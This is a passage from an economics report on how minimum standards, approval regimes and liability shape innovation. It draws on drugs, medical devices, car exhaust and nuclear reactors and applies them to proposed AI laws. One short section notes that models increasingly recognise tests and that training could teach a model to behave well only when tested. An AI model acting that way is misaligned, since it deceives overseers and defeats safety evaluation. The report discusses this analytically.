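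New York's amendment supports the same conclusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Only large developers can face those fines, so only they gained from the cut. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted penalties that also applied to smaller firms.

Investors' interests depend on what they own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and people who fund start-ups generally benefit when it is cheap to enter the market, so his opposition to an approval regime fits that interest. But an investor with a large stake in a leading developer could profit if the regime made it harder for new competitors to enter.

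Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't withdraw a model after release, so a requirement to do so on a regulator's order would be nearly impossible for them to meet. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes a joint letter of 24 July 2026 from model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups. The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. They may well be right, but the argument also suits cloud companies, which can charge for running models that are free to download. Meta released the weights of its Llama models widely through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights, which suggests that a company's commitment to openness can change with its products.

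Safety and consumer groups asked Congress for binding standards, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing frontier development. Most of these people don't sell AI models, so they are unlikely to be protecting an incumbent. Some do have other interests, because mandatory audits would bring work and influence to the organisations that perform them. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models.

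These interests don't settle whether a particular rule is good. Mattel's critics could point to a specific exception and the company that used it, and the same approach would work for the bills now before Congress. A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would deserve the closest look, because even an honest regulator may clear established companies faster when it already knows their work. A start-up waiting behind them would spend money it can't replace.

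## When does a standard turn innovation in a new direction?

A safety standard redirects innovation when firms can meet it by inventing something and expect to profit from the invention. American limits on car exhaust did this, as did the international phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But a standard can also push research in directions that have little to do with safety. The wooden-toy maker, for example, began choosing designs that could share old tests. Long trials can draw drug companies towards treatments that show results quickly. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) notes that Europe's data protection law appears to have shifted firms from radical inventions to small improvements.

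### One budget, two kinds of research

Suppose a firm divides 100 units of research between performance and safety, and each kind yields the square root of what the firm puts in, so four times the research gives twice the result. Without a standard, the firm puts 4 units into safety and 96 into performance. A minimum standard then requires twice as much safety, which takes 16 units of research.

| Case | Units on safety | Units on performance | Safety | Performance | Loss of performance |
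|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 4 | 96 | 2 | 9.80 | – |
| Floor | 16 | 84 | 4 | 9.17 | 6.5% |
| Floor, and 30% of safety research also helps performance | 16 | 84 | 4 | 9.42 | 4.4% |
| Floor, and the budget shrinks by 10% | 16 | 74 | 4 | 8.60 | 12% |

In the third case, performance would have been 9.86 without the floor, because even the original 4 units of safety research helped a little.

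The 6.5 percent loss comes entirely from redirection, since the firm does as much research as before and gets twice the safety. If the budget also shrinks, perhaps because the firm expects to earn less, the loss nearly doubles, and the extra 5.7 percentage points come from a slowdown. To tell redirection from a slowdown, we need to know how much safety improved and how much the firm spent on research in total, as well as how performance changed. The budget could also grow: if the firm added 12 units for safety and kept spending 96 on performance, performance wouldn't fall.

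The first improvement in safety also reduces performance the least. Moving another 12 units into safety would raise safety by only a third and reduce performance by a further 7.4 percent.

### Why the firm chose 4 units

Economists use the term directed technical change for the theory that research goes where it pays. Let w be what buyers pay for a unit of safety when they pay 1 for a unit of performance. A firm that puts x units into performance and y into safety maximises

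√x + w·√y, with x + y = 100.

The best split between safety (y) and performance (x) is y/x = w², where w is how much buyers value safety relative to performance. If a firm chooses 4 units of safety and 96 of performance, its buyers value safety about a fifth as much as performance (w = 0.20). For the firm to choose 16 units of safety voluntarily, w would have to more than double, to 0.44.

A minimum standard substitutes for missing market demand. According to Taylor et al. (2005), private firms have weak incentives to invest in environmental technology because its benefits go to the public, and governments create or destroy demand for particular technologies through regulation.

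Experience can make the change last. Suppose that, by doing the research needed to meet the floor, the firm learns to get twice as much safety from any given amount of research. The best split becomes y/x = 4w², and the firm now voluntarily puts about 14 units into safety. Its safety level rises to 7.6, well above the floor, so the government could repeal the rule and research would stay roughly where the rule had put it. The same process can also lock an industry into a poor technology if the rule favours that technology while firms are still learning.

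Firms sometimes introduce a safety feature before the law requires it. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes how Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in its cars in 1959, nine years before American law required belts in new cars, and let its competitors use the design. Ford had offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained little from it. The American law spread an existing invention, which saves lives but isn't evidence that minimum standards cause invention.

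### Can a rule pay for itself?

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules could make a country's firms more innovative and help them against foreign competitors. Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found the idea ambiguous and split it into three claims.

The weak form of the Porter hypothesis holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, because firms look for cheaper ways to comply. It doesn't promise them a profit. In the strong form, firms overlook some profitable ideas, and the shock of a new rule leads them to products or processes that both comply and earn more. The narrow form limits the claim to certain types of rule, chiefly performance standards. (Meyers and de Streel use "narrow" differently, for rules that steer innovation without adding to it.)

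With the research budget fixed at 100, the floor reduces performance unless each unit of safety research helps performance at least as much as a unit of performance research would. For performance to rise, safety research would have to help it more, and a firm that knew this would already have moved its money. The strong form therefore depends on firms not knowing which research is most profitable for them. Some firms surely make this mistake, but it would be odd to expect it under every regulation.

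Jaffe and Palmer studied American manufacturing industries in the 1970s and 1980s. They compared each industry's spending on pollution control with its later research spending and its successful patent applications, adjusting for industry size, lasting differences between industries and changes that affected all industries. When an industry spent more on pollution control, its research spending rose soon afterwards, but its patents showed little relation to pollution control spending. Jaffe and Palmer said they were describing patterns, not testing Porter's hypothesis.

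More research without more patents might mean that firms paid for routine compliance work, or that their research became less productive. It might also mean that the resulting patents were credited to other industries. The patent office sorts inventions by technology, so a fuel-injection controller developed at General Motors would probably count toward the electronics industry. Companies outside the car industry, mainly catalyst makers, also developed the core technology for the most important invention to come out of the car-exhaust rules, so a study of car companies' patents would miss much of that work.

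Compliance spending is also an imperfect measure of how strict regulation is. A factory that redesigns its process and no longer needs filters spends little on pollution control, so it looks lightly regulated, even though it may be the best example of the innovation Porter thought regulation could prompt.

In earlier work that Jaffe and Palmer discuss, Lanjouw and Mody counted only patents on environmental technology and found that they increased one to two years after compliance costs did. This supports the weak form but doesn't show whether other research shrank as a result, as the economist Richard Schmalensee suggested it would.

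Two decades after Porter's article, Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013) still found the evidence conflicting in *The porter hypothesis at 20*. Meyers and de Streel, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, consider the evidence for the weak form reasonable and the strong form more controversial. On the narrow form, Lanoie and Ambec used a survey of managers in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance* and found that performance standards made firms more likely to invest in environmental research, while technology-based standards had no significant effect. Environmental taxes also had no significant effect, which is surprising because taxes leave firms at least as free to choose their methods.

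Meyers and de Streel seem right to add that a rule stimulates innovation only if firms have a credible path to an alternative. Otherwise, it just makes the old activity more expensive.

### Exhaust, coolants and radiation

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, a target no production car could then meet. Such laws are usually called "technology-forcing" (Equitable Growth, 2016). Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, supported the law because he thought drivers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. In the budget example, his view corresponds to a w close to zero.

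The industry responded with the catalytic converter, which turns harmful gases into less harmful ones before they leave the exhaust pipe. By the late 1970s, the three-way version was the only device on production cars that could meet the toughest limits in the 1970 law, and it did so with little loss of fuel economy or performance. Johnson writes that engineers also began to rethink combustion so that the engine produced less pollution.

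New cars are 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026). That improvement took five decades of tightening rules and many inventions besides the catalytic converter. Still, car makers probably wouldn't have gone nearly so far without the rules, because customers wouldn't pay for it. Lead levels in the air of Los Angeles were also 50 times higher in the 1970s than today, and they fell partly because leaded petrol ruins converters.

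Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are coolants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont had led the market since it introduced Freon in 1930, but by the 1980s smaller manufacturers were pushing prices down. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on CFCs that became a phase-out. In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) reports that DuPont alone spent more than $400 million developing substitutes, while smaller producers fell far behind. DuPont supported the limits and later announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early. Some analysts think it wanted a market with fewer competitors. This would be an example of Salop and Scheffman's strategy of raising rivals' costs, but here the large firm had to develop new products to carry it out, which also benefited the ozone layer.

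The third case involved publicity more than a new minimum standard. In 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that its CT scanners had given about 200 patients roughly eight times the intended dose of radiation over 18 months. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later compared patents on radiation devices with patents on other medical equipment. They found that inventions that reduce radiation risk increased after the news, as did new products, because hospitals had become willing to pay for lower doses. State AI laws built around published safety frameworks depend on a similar reaction from customers. The overdosed patients were the hospital's own, so the reaction may be weaker when AI harms people outside the organization that buys it.

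A standard stops redirecting research once firms can meet it comfortably. The United States kept its fuel-economy standard for cars at 27.5 miles per gallon for years while engines improved. Puller notes that car makers appear to have used the fuel-saving technology to improve performance rather than fuel economy.

### When the regulator keeps raising the floor

Raising the standard whenever technology improves is a flawed remedy, because firms can anticipate it. In 1998 the economist John Maxwell argued that this makes a minimum quality standard a barrier to innovation. Suppose meeting a standard costs a firm $10 million a year, and $15 million of research would halve that cost. If the standard stays the same, the research pays for itself in three years. If the regulator instead raises the standard after one year until compliance costs $10 million again, the firm has spent $15 million to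 save $5 million, and would have been better off without the research.

In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard after seeing the results, and the firms then compete for customers. He compares this with a regulator that can commit to its original standard and so can't revise it after seeing the research.

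| | Research result if the regulator commits | If it can revise | Share of possible benefit achieved, committed | If it can revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.12 | 0 | 98% | 83% |
| Two firms | 0.10 | 0.08 | 100% | 99% |

A lone firm stops innovating altogether. With two firms, this problem almost disappears, because a firm that holds back risks letting its competitor invent something, win a tougher standard and gain a cost advantage. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules.

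This competition can let one company charge its rivals for obeying the law. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. In November the state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent. The standard did lead to cleaner petrol, but in 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties, and courts awarded it 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners that infringed.

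The protection that a second firm provides also depends on secrecy or patents. When 40 percent of each firm's technology leaks to the other in Puller's model, the research result halves to 0.04. At 80 percent, it drops to zero. Leakage has this effect because a firm cannot raise a rival's costs with an invention the rival gets for free. That reason applies generally, though Puller says the numbers depend on the model's particular assumptions.

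Regulators can also encourage delay by being too forgiving. The 1970 Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency suspend its car standards for a year if manufacturers couldn't meet them, which gave car makers a reason to fail. Puller reports that some analysts accuse them of failing deliberately. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes hearings between 1972 and 1975 on whether to suspend the standards. Catalyst makers had the opposite interest, since strict limits would create their market, and their progress made it harder for car companies to claim that the standard was impossible to meet.

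### When the leader moves first

The firm with the highest-quality product in a market may try to influence a minimum standard before regulators set it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, find that such a firm can win a weaker standard by committing early to a quality level, and that this leaves society worse off.

In the earlier two-firm market, the better product had a quality of about 0.25. Buyers and firms together do best when the floor is 0.096, the highest the weaker firm can survive. The leader then chooses a quality of 0.264. If the leader can commit to a quality before the regulator sets the floor, for example by building a production line that is expensive to change, it chooses 0.243. Its product is then closer to the weaker firm's, so price competition is fiercer and the weaker firm can't survive a floor above 0.094.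 A regulator that wants to keep both firms in business therefore can't set the floor any higher. The leader's profit rises by about 1 percent, and the total gain to buyers and firms falls by about 4 percent.

These effects are small, but both products end up worse, and the leader might be praised for acting before the law required it. Lutz and his co-authors conclude that long delays between a decision to regulate and the rules themselves are dangerous. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave developers plenty of time to make such commitments.

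Even a minimum standard that every firm already meets can reduce research. Garella (2004), in *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?*, considers a leading firm that can invest in finding cheaper ways to improve quality and a competitor that can't. Without a standard, the competitor responds to the leader's progress by lowering its own quality, which makes the leader's investment more profitable. A standard set at the competitor's current quality prevents this, so the leader invests less. Garella presents this as a counterexample and doesn't ask whether the lost research was worth having. The result is a useful warning to lawmakers who assume that writing common practice into law changes nothing.

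### Safety research that also sells

A minimum safety standard burdens AI developers much less when much of their safety research also makes models more useful. For example, training a coding assistant to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful to buyers. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that competition on such tasks may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. They also cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align with users' intentions. If so, a rule limiting model size could block the research it was meant to encourage.

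Research on preventing models from helping with biological weapons has much less commercial value. A minimum standard redirects more research in this area, because the market would have funded so little of it. It also slows performance gains more, because less of this research contributes to them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one minimum safety standard for a provider's AI system and another for the products that other firms build with it. Either standard can raise total investment in safety. But if the standard is very strict, the firms may refuse to use the AI system, or its provider may leave the market. In this model, safety training never makes a system less useful, so the trade-off in the budget example doesn't arise.

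Safety methods are also easy to copy once published. Arbel points out that a laboratory that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can't stop competitors from adopting it. In Puller's model, firms whose innovations are easy to copy have the least reason to innovate ahead of a regulator that may raise the standard. Arbel proposes patents with compulsory licences at modest rates, so that the inventor earns something and everyone can still use the method.

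### Filters on an unchanged model

A developer can also meet a standard without changing the model much. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A minimum standard that applied only to what the public can use would permit this arrangement as long as the safeguards worked.

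If safeguards like these needed only 6 units of research instead of 16 to provide the required safety, the floor in the budget example would reduce performance by about 1 percent rather than 6.5 percent. This would hardly slow the developer down, but most of its work would still go into capability, so the floor would do little to redirect its research.

A safeguard added at the end of the process can still do a lot of good, as the catalytic converter did. But unlike catalytic converters, AI safeguards face people who work hard to get around them. And anyone who steals a model can run it without the filters that were separate from it. A regulator worried about theft or determined attackers would therefore have to write its standard for the underlying model, where research is probably more expensive.

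### Research aimed at the test

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2011) distinguishes innovation that complies with a rule from innovation that gets round it. Narrowly drawn rules encourage the second kind. In the best-known example, Volkswagen for years sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

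In the budget example, suppose the firm spends its extra 12 units on learning to pass the safety test. Performance still falls by 6.5 percent, but safety stays at 2, so the public gets a less capable system that is no safer.

A developer could reach the same result without cheating. Arbel cites studies finding that scores on AI safety benchmarks closely track general ability, so ordinary progress can look like progress in safety. Suppose the official score is the firm's safety plus a fifth of its performance. If the firm starts at 3.96 and the pass mark is 4, a 2 percent improvement in performance is enough to pass with no additional safety research.

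European regulators now also test cars on the road. For AI, the nearest equivalents are incident reports and checks on how a model behaves in real use. They matter more as models get better at recognising tests, because training a model to pass could then teach it to behave well only when it recognises a test.

### Paying for safety research instead

Arbel prefers rewards, including a tax credit for safety research, to mandates. Arbel models the credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel argues that those companies already had money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar.

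In the budget example, a credit that covers 51 percent of the cost of safety research leads the firm to choose 16 units of it voluntarily. Taxpayers pay for about 8 of those units, so the firm can spend 92 units on performance instead of 84, and performance falls by only 2 percent.

The firm could collect the credit without changing its research by relabelling 12 units of performance research as safety research, but it couldn't meet the floor on results that way. Arbel admits that telling the two kinds of research apart is the most serious difficulty and proposes audits, but also argues that companies have little reason to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research. Relabelling doesn't require an elaborate scheme, though, and firms could easily and plausibly relabel work that serves both purposes.

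### Have rules moved AI research towards safety?

The case that safety standards could redirect AI innovation is mostly theory and analogy. Arbel's examples of successful incentives come from drugs, appliances and vaccines. The only figure Arbel gives for an AI company's research budget concerns a promise that no law required the company to keep. OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but the team later received only 1 to 2 percent.

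The laws are recent, and even Europe's duties for general-purpose models are only sixteen months old. A developer that changed its research plans because of these laws might not have published the results yet.

More safety papers from the large developers wouldn't show that a standard had redirected their research. Their research budgets have grown quickly, so safety work could double while its share fell. They also have other reasons to do safety work, including customers who want reliable agents, embarrassing incidents and their own fear of catastrophe. A convincing study would need data on how each developer divided staff and computing power between safety and capability before and after a rule took effect, and some check on what the developer counted as safety. Lawmakers could require developers to report that division and have the outside auditors in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER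 Act check it.

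## What did approval regimes do to innovation in drugs, devices and reactors?

When products have needed approval before sale, there have usually been fewer new ones, they have arrived later, and fewer have come from small firms. But in one of the best-measured cases, heart stents, the trials that caused the delay were probably worthwhile because they showed doctors which products worked. These approval regimes are the closest precedents for the MONITOR Act's proposed licence for AI models.

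### The 1962 drug law

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required American drug makers to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In an influential 1973 study of the law, Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. He found an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

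According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law and the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced it halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He also concluded that weaker competition raised prices by a total of $50 million a year, and that sickness and death the missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

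Peltzman also claimed that the share of ineffective drugs did not fall, which would mean the law failed at its main purpose. Suppose 8 of the 42 new drugs each year didn't work. A law that blocked only those would leave 34 good ones. If the law instead cut good and bad drugs in the same proportion, 16 would remain, 3 of them useless, and patients would have lost 21 good drugs to avoid 5 useless ones.

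Economists have argued ever since about how much of this to blame on the law. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) is a comment on the study, published within two years of it. Thalidomide could have made doctors and companies more cautious without any new law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. Thomas's later comparison with Britain, which tried to allow for such trends, still found large losses at smaller American firms. According to a history of drug approval from the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. This increase is far larger than the doubling Peltzman blamed on the law, so much of it must have come later or had other causes.

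His measures are open to question too. Counting drugs gives a cure the same weight as a near copy of an old drug. Before 1962, companies didn't have to run trials to show whether a drug worked, so nobody can be sure how many drugs were useless. A 1977 essay, also available from the Cato Institute, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policymakers gave such studies and concedes that there is no obvious way to decide who is right.

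More recent evidence suggests the answer depends on the product. *Peltzman Revisited* examines two cases in which the FDA eased approval. Easier approval of generic drugs from 2017 brought more sellers and lower prices. It also discouraged the invention of new drugs, but consumers gained more than they lost. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought much larger net benefits, as one would expect in a pandemic, when more people die with every month of delay.

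### The cost of going first

The first company to bring a new type of medical device to the FDA waits longer for approval than those that follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. The data covered devices that entered between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

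Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty and fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* distinguishes between a regulator not understanding how a device works and an applicant not knowing what the application should contain. Stern's evidence points to the second problem, which is much easier to fix.

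Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. On a $100 million project, a company that let a rival go first would save at least $7 million and could copy whatever satisfied the FDA. Small companies are more likely to hold back, so the rule changes who innovates as well as when. Approval doesn't always put early movers at a disadvantage, since earlier studies found that the FDA favoured them in drugs.

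### When the FDA loosened its rules

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility. For Class II, it usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class III, it needs approval supported by clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey that put the average cost at $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III. The 204 firms surveyed were mostly early-stage and had some reason to give high figures.

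Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved established device types to a lower class. The FDA moved 12 types, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, and 56 from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared them with similar types that stayed in the same class and had followed similar trends beforehand.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically clear in the preferred comparison |
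| New firms entering | Up 600%, from about one a decade to seven | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Reported hospitalisations | No consistent change, but the preferred estimate suggests a rise | Down 61–71% |

After the move to Class II, applications to sell new devices jumped at once, while patents rose gradually. Some of those applications must have been for finished products that companies had held back, so the old rules had delayed rather than prevented them. The slow rise in patents suggests that lighter rules also led to new research. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their applications by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced.

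Devices that moved to Class I became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers's main explanation is that their manufacturers lost the defence in court that FDA clearance had given them. Larger firms, which had more assets to lose, increased their safety research most. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose manufacturers had already lost this defence, and the devices' safety didn't change. This is good evidence for Shavell's argument that liability can replace a safety standard when firms can pay damages.

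The FDA chose device types that already looked relatively safe, so the results don't show that it could safely relax its rules for every device. Rogers also estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tended to make safety worse unless the type had existed for about 30 years. For moves to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. These thresholds are probably rough because they come from a small number of devices, but it makes sense that age would matter, since people need time to learn how a product fails.

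### What a longer trial buys

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, European certifiers asked only whether a stent was safe. The FDA also wanted evidence that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to study whether the extra evidence was worth the delay.

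European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached the United States ten months after Europe. The difference in the number of stents overstates what Americans missed, however, because the 81 percent of European products that never reached the United States made up only 23 percent of the stents European doctors used.

In return, doctors got much better evidence. Companies had published a trial for 85 percent of FDA-approved stents, but for only 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe. The trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only stents. The extra patients lengthened a trial by about nine months, which would cost roughly $14 million at the industry's estimate of $1.6 million a month.

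European doctors were often already using a stent while it was in an American trial. As the trials progressed, their use of these stents increased and became steadier, while their use of other stents did neither. Doctors had at first been about equally uncertain about both groups of stents, so Grennan and Town conclude that the doctors were learning from the trials.

Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would do the most good. The best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. Europe also benefited from evidence that the FDA demanded. If the United States had tested as little as Europe, Europeans would have lost 6.4 percent of the value they got from stents.

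This study is the strongest evidence here in favour of approval, but it concerns the requirement to prove that a product works. Both regions required products to be safe, so the study can't show what a stricter or looser safety standard would have done. It also only roughly models how companies decide whether to enter the market, and it may miss some of the inventions that expensive trials discouraged.

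Doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If monitoring after sale had been as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, regulators could have approved stents sooner, raising the total benefit by 15 to 18 percent. This is an upper limit because real monitoring costs money.

### Research that suits the trial

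Approval can also change which products companies try to invent. Companies usually have to show that a new cancer drug extends patients' lives, which takes longer when the patients would live for many years anyway. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) compare a trial for advanced prostate cancer that took 3 years with one for early prostate cancer that took 18.

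A patent typically lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one when they discover the drug. If the trial started that day, the company would have 17 years of protection left after the short trial but only 2 after the long one. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

The pattern holds more widely. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers registered nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, and only about 500 for prevention. For some cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that stands in for survival. Among these, cancers whose patients live longer did not get less research, which suggests that a lack of good ideas for early cancers was not the main constraint.

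Budish and colleagues estimate that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits before drugs go on sale. FDA approval isn't the only cause, because early cancers progress slowly under any rules. The losses also depend on patent law and on how impatient companies are, and the effects of these two factors can't be separated in the data. A government could keep the trials and start the patent term when the drug goes on sale. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes a similar proposal for Europe. In the economic model it cites, three more years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort by about 13 percent.

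### Lawsuits instead of permission

Liability can discourage innovation too, especially when victims sue a supplier because the company that made the product can't pay. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Many patients who had received them sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits, and an increasing number stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

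*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, leaving out the types at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The suppliers' own research on polymers didn't suffer, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

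Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves did less lasting damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Companies facing a major lawsuit became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. The cases lasted seven years on average. Applications recovered afterwards, and patenting did not slow. Devices that companies introduced during or after a lawsuit were also safer.

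An AI developer whose model runs inside thousands of start-ups' products is in much the same position as DuPont. If SAFE AI's liability provision became law, developers might refuse to serve risky fields such as medicine. With approval, they can at least know the cost in advance if the regulator states its requirements clearly.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Safety rules explain only part of the rise in the cost of nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants. Companies usually build things more cheaply with practice, but costs rose for all four standard designs in the study, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

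Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 percent of the increase in reactor construction costs. A 1988 government database report blamed new safety rules and the redesigns they required, but also low morale and poor planning. To separate such causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

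They attribute about 30 percent of that increase to safety inspections and supervision that interrupted work on site, and another 30 percent to research and design changes. Most of the rest came from a decline in productivity, which no regulation directly required. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of management problems such as missing materials and overcrowded work areas.

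Regulation's true share is probably above 30 percent, since some of the design changes also served safety. But the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in the earlier years, so the shares may differ for the rest of the plant. Jessika Trancik, who helped lead the research, said in MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* that designs needed to be more resilient to changing conditions, including safety rules.

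These figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in one night, so none of them measures licensing delay. If a company borrows at 8 percent, a year's delay costs it $8 million in interest when it has spent $100 million on planning, and $400 million when it has spent $5 billion on a half-built plant. A rule that changes during construction can therefore cost the company far more than a slow decision beforehand.

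The United States is trying to speed up reactor licensing. An executive order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal in July 2026. In October, the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies use results from government demonstration reactors in their applications, but they must still account for any differences in design or location.

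A second rule sets a target of about a year for most contested hearings, which often took several years. Hearings will run alongside the technical review, and the safety standards will stay the same (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the commission also told its independent expert committee to concentrate on novel designs and serious safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). These changes mostly shorten the wait without lowering the standard. The NRC also wants to drop requirements it considers outdated, which may both shorten the wait and lower the standard (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). It is too early to know whether any of this will lead to cheaper or better reactors.

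### An FDA for AI?

An "FDA for AI" would be an agency that decides whether a developer has provided enough evidence to release each model. The MONITOR Act comes closest to creating one among the bills now in Congress. Evidence from medical regulation suggests that delays under such an agency would hurt small developers most.

Unclear criteria could be a bigger problem for AI than for medicine, because frontier models keep gaining abilities that no regulator has assessed. In Stern's terms, almost every applicant would be a pioneer. OpenAI, for example, had no written standard to prepare for with GPT-5.6. Stern's findings suggest that regulators could make an easy improvement by publishing the tests and pass marks before developers apply, though some developers might then train for the tests.

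Trustworthy evidence would be valuable for AI as well. A hospital that can't judge a model itself might buy it after reading an independent evaluation, just as European doctors used stents more as American trials progressed. Those sales would offset part of the burden of approval for developers. But current safety tests resemble surrogate endpoints. They use a model's score in a simulated attack to estimate the harm it would do in the world, and nobody has checked how well those scores predict harm as carefully as doctors can check whether a drug extends lives.

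Rogers's results are also a reason not to regulate frontier models as lightly as suits contact lenses. The FDA relaxed its rules after decades of experience with a product, while frontier developers are still discovering how their models fail. If Congress did create a licence, it would be wise not to let approval shield developers from lawsuits, since the deregulated devices seem to have become safer because their manufacturers lost that shield.

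### Where the comparison breaks down

A device may sell for ten years, and a delay of 7.2 months uses up 6 percent of that time. If a new AI model stays competitive for six months, the same delay would use up all of it. A trial like those for stents would produce excellent evidence, but by the time it finished, few people would still want the model. An AI regulator would need to decide in days or weeks, or let developers release a model to a few users while testing continued.

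Developers can also change a model after approval, and users can give it new tools or, if they have the weights, retrain it. Developers' ability to update models makes some mistakes easier to correct than in medical devices. A developer can repair a faulty safeguard overnight, while replacing a faulty implant requires surgery. But the regulator has to decide which changes need fresh approval. If it exempted any update no more than 5 percent riskier than the last version, ten updates could make the model 63 percent riskier than the one it had approved. Comparing each update with the approved version would avoid this, though that version might soon be a poor guide to what the updated model could do.

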